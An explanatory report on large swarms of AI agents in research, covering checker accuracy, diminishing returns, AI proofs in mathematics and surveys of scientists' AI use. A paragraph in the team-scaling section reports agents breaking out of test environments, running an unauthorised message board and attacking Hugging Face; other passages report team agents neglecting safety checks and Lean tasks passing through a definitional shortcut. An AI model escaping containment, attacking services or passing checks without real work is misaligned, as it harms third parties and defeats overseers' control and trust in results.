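Even a swarm that is certain to find the right answer somewhere still needs a way to pick it out. Suppose that agents make 10,000 attempts with *p* = 0.001. On average 10 are correct and 9,990 are wrong. An automated checker then examines them all. It accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts 1% of the wrong ones, so it passes

$$10 + 0.01 \times 9{,}990 \approx 110$$

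answers, of which about 9% are correct. This checker is right 99% of the time, and yet ten out of eleven of the results it accepts are false.

Running more agents doesn't improve the share. With 100,000 attempts there would be 100 correct answers and 999 wrong ones in the pile, and someone would have ten times as much to read. In general, if the checker accepts a share *s* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

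$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f},$$

in which the number of attempts does not appear. If the swarm stops at the first answer that passes, that answer has about a 9% chance of being right, whereas the formula for repeated tries would suggest near certainty.

For nine out of ten accepted answers to be correct, the checker could let through only about one in every 9,000 wrong answers. Harder problems require a stricter checker, because a smaller share of the answers is correct. This makes it difficult to use swarms on problems at the edge of what models can do.

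A second checker can help a lot. If it also accepts 1% of wrong answers, and its errors are independent of the first checker's, only about one of the 9,990 wrong answers will pass both, and 91% of the accepted answers will be correct. But if it is another copy of the same model and accepts half of the wrong answers that the first accepted, 50 wrong answers will remain alongside the 10 correct ones, and only 17% of the accepted answers will be correct. Gusev and Bernal Neira had a fresh agent review every result. A fresh agent has no stake in the argument and no memory of writing it, but it may still have the same gaps in knowledge.

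In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean accepts practically no invalid proofs. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, and Gusev and Bernal Neira list this among the tasks of the people who reviewed the Navier–Stokes proof. But the reviewers have only one statement to check this way, however many agents worked on the proof. In fields without such a tool, ruling out a plausible wrong answer may take a week in a laboratory.

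### How much effort do the agents duplicate?

Economists had a way to describe diminishing returns to researchers long before AI agents existed. In a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995, *L* researchers supply an effective effort of

$$L^{\lambda},$$

where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If λ is below 1, some of them repeat each other's work.

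A simple example shows how duplicated work causes the loss. Suppose a field has 1,000 promising ideas and each researcher independently picks one at random. A hundred researchers will cover about 95 different ideas, but a thousand will cover only about 632, because many will pick the same ones. (The arithmetic is the same as for repeated tries, with *p* = 1/1,000.) Ten thousand will cover practically all the ideas, which is only 1.6 times as many as a thousand researchers cover. Under a single exponent λ, each doubling of researchers would help by the same factor. In this example each doubling helps less than the one before, so λ is only a rough summary.

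With λ = 0.75, ten times as many agents supply 5.6 times the effort, and 10,000 agents do as much as 1,000 agents whose work never overlapped. With λ = 0.5, they do only as much as 100. If research kept the same share of the chips, the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity would increase effective effort 3.1-fold with λ = 0.75 and 2.1-fold with λ = 0.5.

The last agent to join looks worse than the average one. With λ = 0.5, adding one agent to a swarm of 10,000 raises the effective effort by

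$$\sqrt{10{,}001}-\sqrt{10{,}000} \approx 0.005,$$

or one two-hundredth of what a single agent does alone. A customer who pays $11.40 per agent-hour would be paying about $2,300 for each extra hour of effective effort. For a problem as famous as Navier–Stokes, someone may well think that a good price. For an ordinary journal article, it would make more sense to run a small team and start another one on a different question.

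Nobody knows what λ is for AI agents, and it could plausibly be higher or lower than it is for people. Rival human groups often keep their plans secret until they publish, whereas a swarm of agents can share a list of everything its members have tried. But two copies of one model may start from the same idea, which two mathematicians from different countries probably wouldn't do.

Agents can organise themselves to some extent. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal security tests, agents broke out of their isolated environments and turned an online service into an unauthorised message board. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board over six days, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. No human directed the attack. The incident shows that hundreds of agents can work together for days, but not how much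 of their work was redundant.

### What happens when researchers add agents to a team?

A team also has to pass information around, which uses tokens and introduces errors. Kim, Gu, Park and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working independently, agents given work by a coordinator, agents talking directly to each other, and agents that had a coordinator but could also talk directly. They tested 180 configurations, with models from three families, on four benchmarks covering financial analysis, web browsing, planning and office tasks. Every configuration had the same tools and a comparable token budget.

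The results depended heavily on whether the task could be split up. On financial analysis, where one agent can look at revenue while another looks at costs, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks, where each step changes what the next one has to be, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, since there was little left to gain and coordination still used tokens. Compared with a single agent, errors grew 17-fold when agents worked independently and about fourfold when a coordinator could catch some of them.

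Models have improved a lot since then, so the 45% threshold may have moved. The fixed budget also makes the test harder for teams than real deployment would be, because each new agent took tokens from the others. A company that buys more chips can give every agent its own. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to organise a given amount of computing than about what more computing would bring. But the planning result would be hard to improve by buying more computing, because extra agents cannot start a step until they know how the previous one turned out. Research includes tasks that divide easily among a hundred agents, such as a literature search, and tasks that mostly do not, such as a long derivation that nobody has yet found a way to break into lemmas.

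Runs on real research problems are much larger. Anthropic's work on the zeta function used about sixty subagents and 31 million tokens of mathematics, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used about 4,000 times as many tokens. Because the two companies used different models on different problems, comparing the runs can't show how much the additional tokens helped. To estimate λ, someone would have to run swarms of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents several times each on the same set of open problems and count the solutions. The largest runs would cost millions of dollars each at customers' prices. A university could afford to run smaller swarms on easier problems, which would at least show whether the returns fall off as quickly as they do in the simple models.

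Larger teams may also check their work less carefully. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) investigated why teams of agents can behave less safely than one agent alone. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, an effect known from human groups in which everyone assumes that someone else will deal with a problem. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Letting them talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work did not reliably help.

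The experiment was about safety, and agents may not neglect a gap in a proof exactly as they neglect a security hole. If they do, many more false results could be accepted. In the example with 10,000 attempts, suppose that a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers when working alone but 2% when working in a team. The number of false results doubles to about 200, and the share of accepted answers that are correct drops from 9% to 5%. The remedies that worked for Srinivasan and colleagues were easy to apply. Teams did better when one agent was the named safety lead, or when the coordinator published a safety specification for the others to follow. A research swarm could try the same with a named agent whose only job is to look for mistakes.

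## What have large runs of AI agents achieved in mathematics and theory?

Between August and November 2026, AI systems settled the Navier–Stokes problem, proved the Riemann hypothesis and answered the two biggest open questions in optimisation. Most of these results came from models that only their developers could use, so they don't show what a university could do with the models it can buy. Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment is less well known, but it is the closest test of the frozen-model claim because it used public models.

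### The zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann zeta function describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all of the function's zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians could not prove this for every zero, so they tried to prove it for as large a share as possible, and by 2020 they had reached 41.6%.

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the full hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents (agents started by another agent). Two of them developed the key ideas, with suggestions from 13 others. Another 30 looked for new ideas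 and found none, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write a paper. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

Claude raised the proven share of zeros on the line to 67.2%, though it did not prove the hypothesis. Its argument combines a recent series of papers by four number theorists with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Supporters of the frozen-model claim expect agents to find untried combinations like this in the literature.

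The subagents tested the result against known zeros, downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had found it before, and proved it again from scratch. Two Anthropic mathematicians then studied the proof, and Claude and another employee translated it into Lean. The paper lists Claude as its author. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that someone has since reached the same bounds by a different method. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* pointed out that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a proof, and Anthropic did not expect Claude's technique to lead to one.

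### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity changes under pressure, friction and outside forces. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. In symbols, the equations are

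$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0,$$

where *u* is the velocity, *p* the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* the outside force. Setting ν to zero gives the simpler Euler equations. Most people who talk about "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the case with no outside force, *f* = 0. But Clay's official statement also accepts a blowup under a smooth force, which gives mathematicians more freedom because they can choose a force that helps.

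In late August 2026, OpenAI was training a new internal model. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff gave different groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, so that some tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth while others tried to construct a blowup.

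Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on a supposedly easier problem and found a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force acting on the fluid. In response, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched to a further trained version of the model partway through.

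A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof. The solution in the proof is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, spinning ever faster while its total energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra, which was already public, translated the proof into Lean. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives told reporters that the effort cost "millions of dollars", which is more than the outside guess of about one million. On 11 September the Clay Institute said that the problem "has apparently been settled". OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

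### Who deserves the credit?

The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to make fluids blow up by adding smaller and smaller waves to a flow. The larger waves amplify the smaller ones exponentially, until the smaller ones dominate and the next round can begin (Tao, 2026). Their method needed an outside force that was not quite smooth. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, spent about a year extending it to smooth forces with the help of Claude and Codex.

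According to Scientific American, progress was slow until 15 August, when they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They posted the result, with a Lean proof, the day before OpenAI's announcement. Tao says outside events forced them to release it far earlier than planned.

Buckmaster says that OpenAI started its run after hearing of the pair's progress. OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted the run and that it later learned the rumour was about them, but it denies that its staff or agents saw any of their work before it was public. It also says that its proofs differ significantly from theirs, and it recognises their priority on the Euler equations with a force. In its announcement, OpenAI concedes that de-identified data from their use of its products might have helped to improve its models. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that OpenAI says an investigation ruled out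 any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts.

Even if no mathematical idea leaked, the rumour suggested that some of these problems were within reach. A company that starts a run after hearing such news has better odds than one that picks a famous problem without it, so the 88 hours are a poor guide to how long the next problem will take. Axios notes that the dispute also raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. If many decide that they can't, wide deployment will help science less than the models' abilities would allow.

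Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof for the case without an outside force on 20 November. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says experts had expected that its strategy might work. A computer builds an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on AI and supplied a Lean proof. Tao thinks the paper still needs work before it is a properly written proof, whereas their proof for the Euler equations, written with Matei Coiculescu, is already readable.

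### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to a large family of related functions. In October, an AI had proved the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, under which the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the strip that contains them. Experts worked through that proof, and a mathematician called its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

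*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude found the November proof. Alpöge had been combining two ideas that worked in a simplified problem, and he identified the setting in which the same tricks might work for the real one. Claude then suggested dozens of steps that amazed him, and near the end it "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result, to 16 November, so the last stretch took about six weeks.

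The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Alpöge said publicly that it fills more than 250,000 pages (Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). Reading it at 20 pages a day would take 34 years.

Checking it took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four criteria that the proof meets:

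1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had carefully vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
3. The code proves that exact statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several proof checkers accept the proof. Two of these come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

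Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independently written checker went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

### Linear programming and the Hirsch conjecture

Linear programming means getting the most out of limited resources, such as deciding how many loaves and cakes a bakery should make with the flour and oven time it has. Computers solve such problems quickly in practice, but nobody knew whether an efficient algorithm could solve every one in a number of arithmetic steps that depends only on the number of products and limits, not on how many digits the numbers have. OpenAI released such an algorithm on 24 November 2026.

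In the same batch, it released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The constraints in a linear programme define a shape with flat faces, and Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that if the shape has *n* faces and *d* dimensions, a path of at most *n* − *d* edges joins any two corners. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, and three edges are enough to join any two of its corners. Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but the path it needed was only about 5% longer than Hirsch's limit. Researchers then asked whether a larger bound, perhaps much larger but still polynomial in *n* and *d*, always holds.

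OpenAI's model showed that no polynomial in a polytope's dimension and number of facets (flat sides) bounds the number of edges needed to get from one corner to another. The simplex method, a popular algorithm that walks along these edges, must therefore take more steps from some starting corners than any polynomial bound allows, however it chooses its edges.

Mathematicians had also tried a large collaboration on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls 16 Polymath projects between 2009 and 2021, in which volunteers worked on open problems together online. The project on this conjecture, in 2010, did not settle it. It is unclear whether OpenAI used large numbers of agents to disprove it. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, the 57-page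 proof passed verification in Lean, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing it used, what instructions it gave the model or how much people steered the model.

### How many attempts fail?

OpenAI's September effort used about 300 billion tokens, of which 130 billion went to Navier–Stokes. Its announcement reports only one solution from the other 170 billion, for the Euler equations. Later that month, OpenAI said that the same model had resolved more than 100 further open problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of selected areas, lists 188 papers that the company had published by 7 October, in 103 groups of related results. OpenAI warns that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The catalogue doesn't record how many problems the model attempted, so we can't use it to estimate how often the model fails, even if every paper is correct.

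The screening of 700 Erdős problems, which Google DeepMind ran in early 2026, does have a denominator. As shares of all the problems, its results look like this:

| Stage | Number | Share of all problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems screened | 700 | 100% |
| Candidate solutions flagged | 212 | 30% |
| Solutions graded | 200 | 29% |
| Correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct and meaningful | 13 | 2% |

A solution counted as meaningful if it answered the question Erdős intended, because some problem statements also have a trivial reading. Most of the 13 meaningful solutions were rediscoveries, so at most six were new. That is less than 1% of the problems, and graders had to assess more than 30 solutions for each new one.

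The results of an earlier test on many problems look better because its goal was easier. In 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves candidate solutions by trial and error, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have found any one of the improvements in a few months.

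In May 2026, a newer agent solved nine open Erdős problems, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026). That agent checks each step in Lean, which would have automatically rejected the 137 wrong solutions that graders had to weed out in the earlier sweep. The newer count doesn't establish a higher success rate, since the agent may have attempted different problems. Repeating the whole sweep with a model from late 2026 would show how much the rate has risen.

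### What did public models do without any ideas from people?

Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their agents a scope and a set of papers, but no scientific ideas. The scope ranged from one topic to a whole field. The agents had usually collected the papers themselves, and they could search for more and install any software they needed. The researchers told them to make substantial, original and correct contributions, and to keep going even after a publishable result, which they should treat as a milestone.

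The two researchers also decided when the agents should write papers or Lean proofs and which of the agents' own topics to write up, but they did not correct any of the science.

The earliest runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Everything ran on one machine, through four subscriptions costing $800 a month in total. At pay-per-use prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000. The runs used thousands of agents in total, and agents from one developer checked work by agents from the other.

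Two of the five theoretical areas are in optimisation: mixed-integer nonlinear programming, where some unknowns must be whole numbers, and quantum interior-point methods, which are algorithms for quantum computers. The others are molecular thermodynamics, transport theory and aggregation kinetics (how particles clump together and break apart). In a sixth area, catalysis, the researchers asked for plans for laboratory experiments.

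The agents produced material for 45 papers, including 22 complete drafts, and eight experimental programmes. Most of the claimed advances are small. For example, one draft is about how large a heat reservoir must be for a system of size *N* that is changing phase. Earlier work had shown that a reservoir on the order of *N*² is enough. The agents claim that the right scale for the systems they studied is *N*^1.5, which is about a hundred times smaller when *N* is 10,000. A few drafts contain larger claims. One disproves a published conjecture in optimisation, with a Lean proof of its main result, and in another the agents claim to resolve three more conjectures.

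Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they have not yet confirmed that the Lean statements match the claims in the drafts. The agents made errors, some of them major, but caught every one that the researchers know of before a person looked at the work. In one case, they reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent later found that the program checking the certificates had accepted invalid steps. Only 188 of the 269 certificates were valid, although none of the bounds turned out to be false. A new run certified bounds for 203 problems.

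The researchers estimate that reviewing all 53 items at three working days each would take one person more than seven months. At pay-per-use prices, each item cost roughly

$$\frac{\$15{,}000}{53} \approx \$280$$

to produce. Three days of a researcher who earns $75,000 a year cost about $900, so checking an item costs around three times as much as producing it. How good a bargain this is depends on how many items are correct and new. If half are, each good one takes six days of checking, and if a tenth are, it takes 30. A researcher in these fields typically publishes a few papers a year, so even 30 days per paper could be an improvement, provided that the papers are equally valuable.

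The experiment therefore provides some support for the frozen-model claim in theoretical fields. Without further training, public models produced plausible research of ordinary size at low cost. But the experiment had no comparison group working without agents, and the share of good results is unknown. It is also hard to tell how much of the output needed the newer models, because the part that used GPT-5.6 Sol covered mainly the narrowest scope.

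### How have mathematicians responded?

On 11 September, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration against AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark. They called this practice "detrimental to the science of mathematics" and to the mathematical community, and asked mathematicians, the companies and society to deal with it urgently.

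Five days before OpenAI announced its proof, Tao (2026) explained one way a solution could do harm. Engineers already know what fluid simulations can and can't do, so a proof about blowup would hardly change weather forecasts. The problem matters to mathematicians mostly for the methods they would have to invent to solve it. If an AI produces a solution that nobody understands, mathematicians may lose a reason to develop those methods and gain nothing they can use elsewhere.

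A proof can bring real progress even if nobody reads it, though less than one whose methods people can use on other problems. For example, many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and now that it is proved, all of them hold without that assumption. Tao expects mathematicians to take some time to digest the proof, though he notes that they can at least ask Alpöge for help. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively.

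Gusev and Bernal Neira share the concern about rushed announcements, but doubt that aiming AI at famous problems is itself harmful, and point out that anyone with access to the models can now do it. OpenAI has set up an independent group of mathematicians, hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, to advise it on assessing and releasing results. Buckmaster would rather discuss how training students, refereeing and assigning credit are affected when a mathematician with a language model can do such work in a month. Huiberts, who works on optimisation, felt that the two November results were inevitable and marked "the end of an era".

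### Did more agents, better models or human guidance make the difference?

OpenAI changed several things at once during the Navier–Stokes run, so nobody can say exactly how much using 10,000 agents contributed. The Euler result suggests that the model mattered a great deal. About 100 agents solved that famous problem, which had been open for generations, in 50 hours. That is 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the 880,000 that the full run took. A run with 1,000 agents might also have solved Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI has not reported one.

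Running a large number of agents was not sufficient either. The September effort covered all the open Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, but OpenAI reported no proof of the hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude found a proof in November, when they had the intermediate results from October and a mathematician who knew where to look. Tao mentions "an internal AI model" but doesn't give a number of agents.

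The human contribution varied widely. Alpöge supplied mathematical direction that very few people could have given. OpenAI's staff moved agents between problems and spread the best ideas. Sumner supplied almost nothing except encouragement, which Anthropic thinks helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism. Gómez-Serrano found that telling AlphaEvolve "You can do this" also seemed to help.

Researchers everywhere could try the models behind the best results on their own problems if developers released them, even if all training stopped today. Until that release, the famous proofs are better evidence for the claim about next year, since companies often release models of a given strength within months of building them.

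Mathematics suits large runs of agents unusually well because Lean can reject thousands of failed attempts without anyone reading them. But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a swarm in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. Alpöge's proof avoided this problem because experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. In less formalised areas, someone has to check the definitions behind a new result, and most of science has no equivalent of Lean. In catalysis, for example, Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents ranked four laboratory programmes by promise, but nobody has yet run any of the experiments.

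## How much does AI speed up research that depends on experiments?

A biologist who wants to know whether a newly designed protein works has to make it and test it in living cells. This takes weeks, and the test may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the design. AI's success in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to its effect on research in biology, chemistry or medicine. The best data on those fields come from AI companies' studies of how scientists use their products.

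### What do scientists use AI for?

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues, September 2026), from Google, Google DeepMind and the MIT FutureTech research group, is the widest of these studies. It combined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Classifiers then narrowed the 15 million interactions by removing private and educational conversations, keeping the occupations in which research is common, and picking out the scientific work.

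Nearly half of the surveyed scientists use AI every day. They use language models for general analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialised models, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, for predictions within one field. These two kinds of work overlap little, so renting a thousand more agents would give a laboratory more help with analysis, coding and manuscripts but wouldn't improve AlphaFold's predictions.

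OpenAI's study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), followed in November and analysed messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a free ChatGPT plan for researchers. The sample contained 580,186 scientific messages from five weeks in August and September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). Reading and learning made up 27.7% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication another 26.9%. Scientists followed up about a third of requests by asking for clarification, checking or a revision, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise.

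Only 0.4% of the messages asked the AI to carry out research by itself from start to finish. Even the heaviest users mostly ask for small tasks. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT for academic researchers*, nearly 7% of requests from the top 20% of users in each field were for tasks that would take a person four hours or more, compared with 3.5% of requests from everyone else. So these studies describe scientists using AI as an assistant. We can't use them to predict what a large group of AI agents would do for the same laboratory, although they suggest that few laboratories have tried this.

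All of these companies sell the products they studied, as does Anthropic, which analysed 207,000 research sessions for *AI for scientific discovery* (2026).

### How much should we trust the time savings?

The scientists in the Google survey said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and that they put most of the time back into research. If they work 45 hours a week, the same output would take 52 hours without AI, which is a speed-up of

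$$\frac{52}{45} \approx 1.16.$$

Scientists also have to check what the AI produces. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the time saved on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved don't already account for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it has a speed-up of about 1.12.

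OpenAI got a much higher figure when it surveyed 251 of its scientists. They estimated that the same work at the same quality would take 1.9 times as long without AI, and that coding would take almost three times as long (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, citing *Nature*'s coverage of the study).

The two results may be more compatible than they look. OpenAI's figure is an average over eight kinds of research work, so it doesn't measure how much of a scientist's week goes on each. Someone who codes three times as fast with AI and spends four hours a week on code would have needed twelve hours without it. The eight hours saved are close to the average in Google's survey. OpenAI's participants had also applied for extra access to AI and chosen to answer a survey about it, so they are probably keener on AI than most. Google recruited its scientists through online panels, which may have attracted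 frequent AI users too.

Self-reports like these help show which tasks AI helps with and what people do with the time they save. They measure speed much less reliably, because respondents have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, and METR's trial with programmers showed how wrong such guesses can be. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told *Nature* that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. Some of the work might also never have been done without AI. If a biologist needs only one chart but asks AI for ten versions, AI has not saved the time it would take to draw all ten by hand.

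None of this measures discoveries. OpenAI asked its scientists to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and 72% expected AI to bring it forward by at least three years. Taking seven years instead of ten is a speed-up of 1.4 times. But this is a forecast, and the respondents may well have assumed that models would improve over the decade.

Assigning places by lottery would give better evidence. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI planned to award 50,000 more places on the plan to the first people who applied, starting in late November. If OpenAI had instead drawn lots among the applicants, economists could have compared the winners' research with the losers' a few years later.

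### Where does the time go in a biology project?

Blekhman argues that most delays in biomedical research are physical, institutional or human, and that AI shortens almost none of them. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and the application may be rejected. Mice with the right genes take many months to breed, and some disease models give no useful result until the animals have grown old. Universities have to approve animal work, and they have to negotiate agreements before sharing data or materials. Experiments also fail and have to be repeated.

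A hypothetical example shows how these delays add up for a laboratory that wants to test whether a compound slows an eye disease in mice. The durations are invented, except for the wait for funding, which is the middle of Blekhman's range.

| Step | Months without AI | Months with current AI | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | 3 | 1 | Reading and discussion |
| Designing the study and applying for a grant | 3 | 1 | Planning and writing |
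| Waiting for funding | 15 | 15 | The funder's review |
| Getting approval for animal work | 3 | 3 | The university's committee |
| Breeding mice and doing the bench work | 20 | 18 | Growth, ageing and failed experiments |
| Analysing the data | 4 | 1 | Coding and checking |
| Writing the paper | 3 | 1 | Writing |
| Peer review and revision | 9 | 9 | Reviewers and extra experiments |
| **Total** | **60** | **49** | |

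AI makes the desk work (the question, the design, the analysis and the writing) more than three times as fast, and saves two months at the bench because a model helps to debug failed protocols. The project still takes 49 months, a speed-up of

$$\frac{60}{49} \approx 1.22.$$

Even if the desk work took no time, the speed-up would rise only to a factor of 1.33. The gain is smaller in Blekhman's own example, where reading and forming hypotheses take up just 5% of a project, so making them 100 times faster would shorten it by less than 5%.

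Blekhman would rather see funders answer within four weeks and journals publish within two weeks. In the table, those two changes would cut the project from 49 months to about 26, which is 2.3 times as fast as the original. They would require reforms at thousands of institutions but not better AI.

This argument is about how long one project takes, but a field can also make progress by running more projects at once. A laboratory can work on one project while a funder considers the proposal for another. If AI saves each researcher seven hours a week, the laboratory might run six projects instead of five, even if each takes almost as long as before. That only works if the laboratory is short of people's time. In OpenAI's survey, where scientists could choose up to three constraints, 52% chose limited time or staff, 44% limited funding and 26% difficulty in validating or reproducing results.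 So more labour would help about half of them, though many of those scientists may also lack the money to use it.

The bottleneck also seems to be moving. In the Google survey, 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had shifted towards later stages of research over the past two years. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of respondents, and about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering, named physical experiments or data collection as the bottleneck. Fields that can test ideas on a computer have less of this problem, but they still need computing power and good data.

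### What if AI stopped improving?

TsviBT (2026), in *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, asks what would happen to biology if AI capabilities levelled off because of regulation or a technical plateau. The essay defines "current-shape AI" as AI with broadly the same mix of abilities as today's, including models that know more, run faster and make fewer mistakes, and models with ordinary additional training, for example in simulated robotics. The definition excludes systems built on substantially new architectures or methods. It is looser than the frozen-model claim and covers much of what people expect from next year's models.

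According to TsviBT, near-term AI might speed up some tasks by a factor of 10, 100 or more, but would speed up others only a little, such as novel experiment design and conceptual understanding. A biologist could therefore finish the first kind of task much sooner and still not know which experiment would settle the question.

In the table, improving experiment design would help more than speeding up the reading any further. Suppose better choices halved the original 20 months at the bench, because the laboratory skipped experiments that were never going to work. The project would then take 41 months, a speed-up of 1.46, which is more than the laboratory would gain if desk work took no time. This is an important gap in the argument from bottlenecks, because AI might reduce the number of mice a project has to age even though it can't make them age faster.

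Specialised models have sometimes sped up research that depends on experiments. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* quotes the malaria researcher Matthew Higgins, whose team had struggled for years to work out a protein's structure until they combined their data with AlphaFold's prediction. Epoch AI notes that such stories don't establish the average saving, and considers how far AI will reduce the volume of laboratory work an open question. If TsviBT is right that AI like today's helps only a little with designing new kinds of experiment, the saving will come mainly in areas like protein structure, where researchers have spent decades collecting large, clean datasets.

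### Is a longer list of ideas worth anything?

AI has already given many scientists more ideas than they can test. In the Google survey, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. In OpenAI's study, 68% of the scientists had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, according to the company's own summary, *Science at the Frontier*.

The better a laboratory can rank the extra ideas, the more they help. Suppose it can test ten ideas a year and one idea in ten is right, so it makes one discovery a year on average. Now AI supplies thirty ideas a year, of which three are right on average. If the laboratory picks ten at random, it still averages one discovery a year and leaves twenty ideas untested. If it could rank them perfectly, it would average three discoveries a year without running more experiments.

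Nobody knows where real laboratories fall between one and three. Codreanu told Gamble that his team did not assess the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. A reader of Blekhman's essay proposes an easy way to find out. Each time a laboratory tests an AI system's top-ranked candidates, it could include two or three that the system ranked lower. If the top-ranked candidates don't succeed more often over many such screens, the ranking doesn't help the laboratory choose what to test.

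The same reader describes a case involving Robin, an AI system that found a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed an experiment with cells taken directly from the eye and fragments of real photoreceptors, but the laboratory used a standard cell line and beads, which were quicker to get. So a laboratory may change even a good experimental design to suit the materials available.

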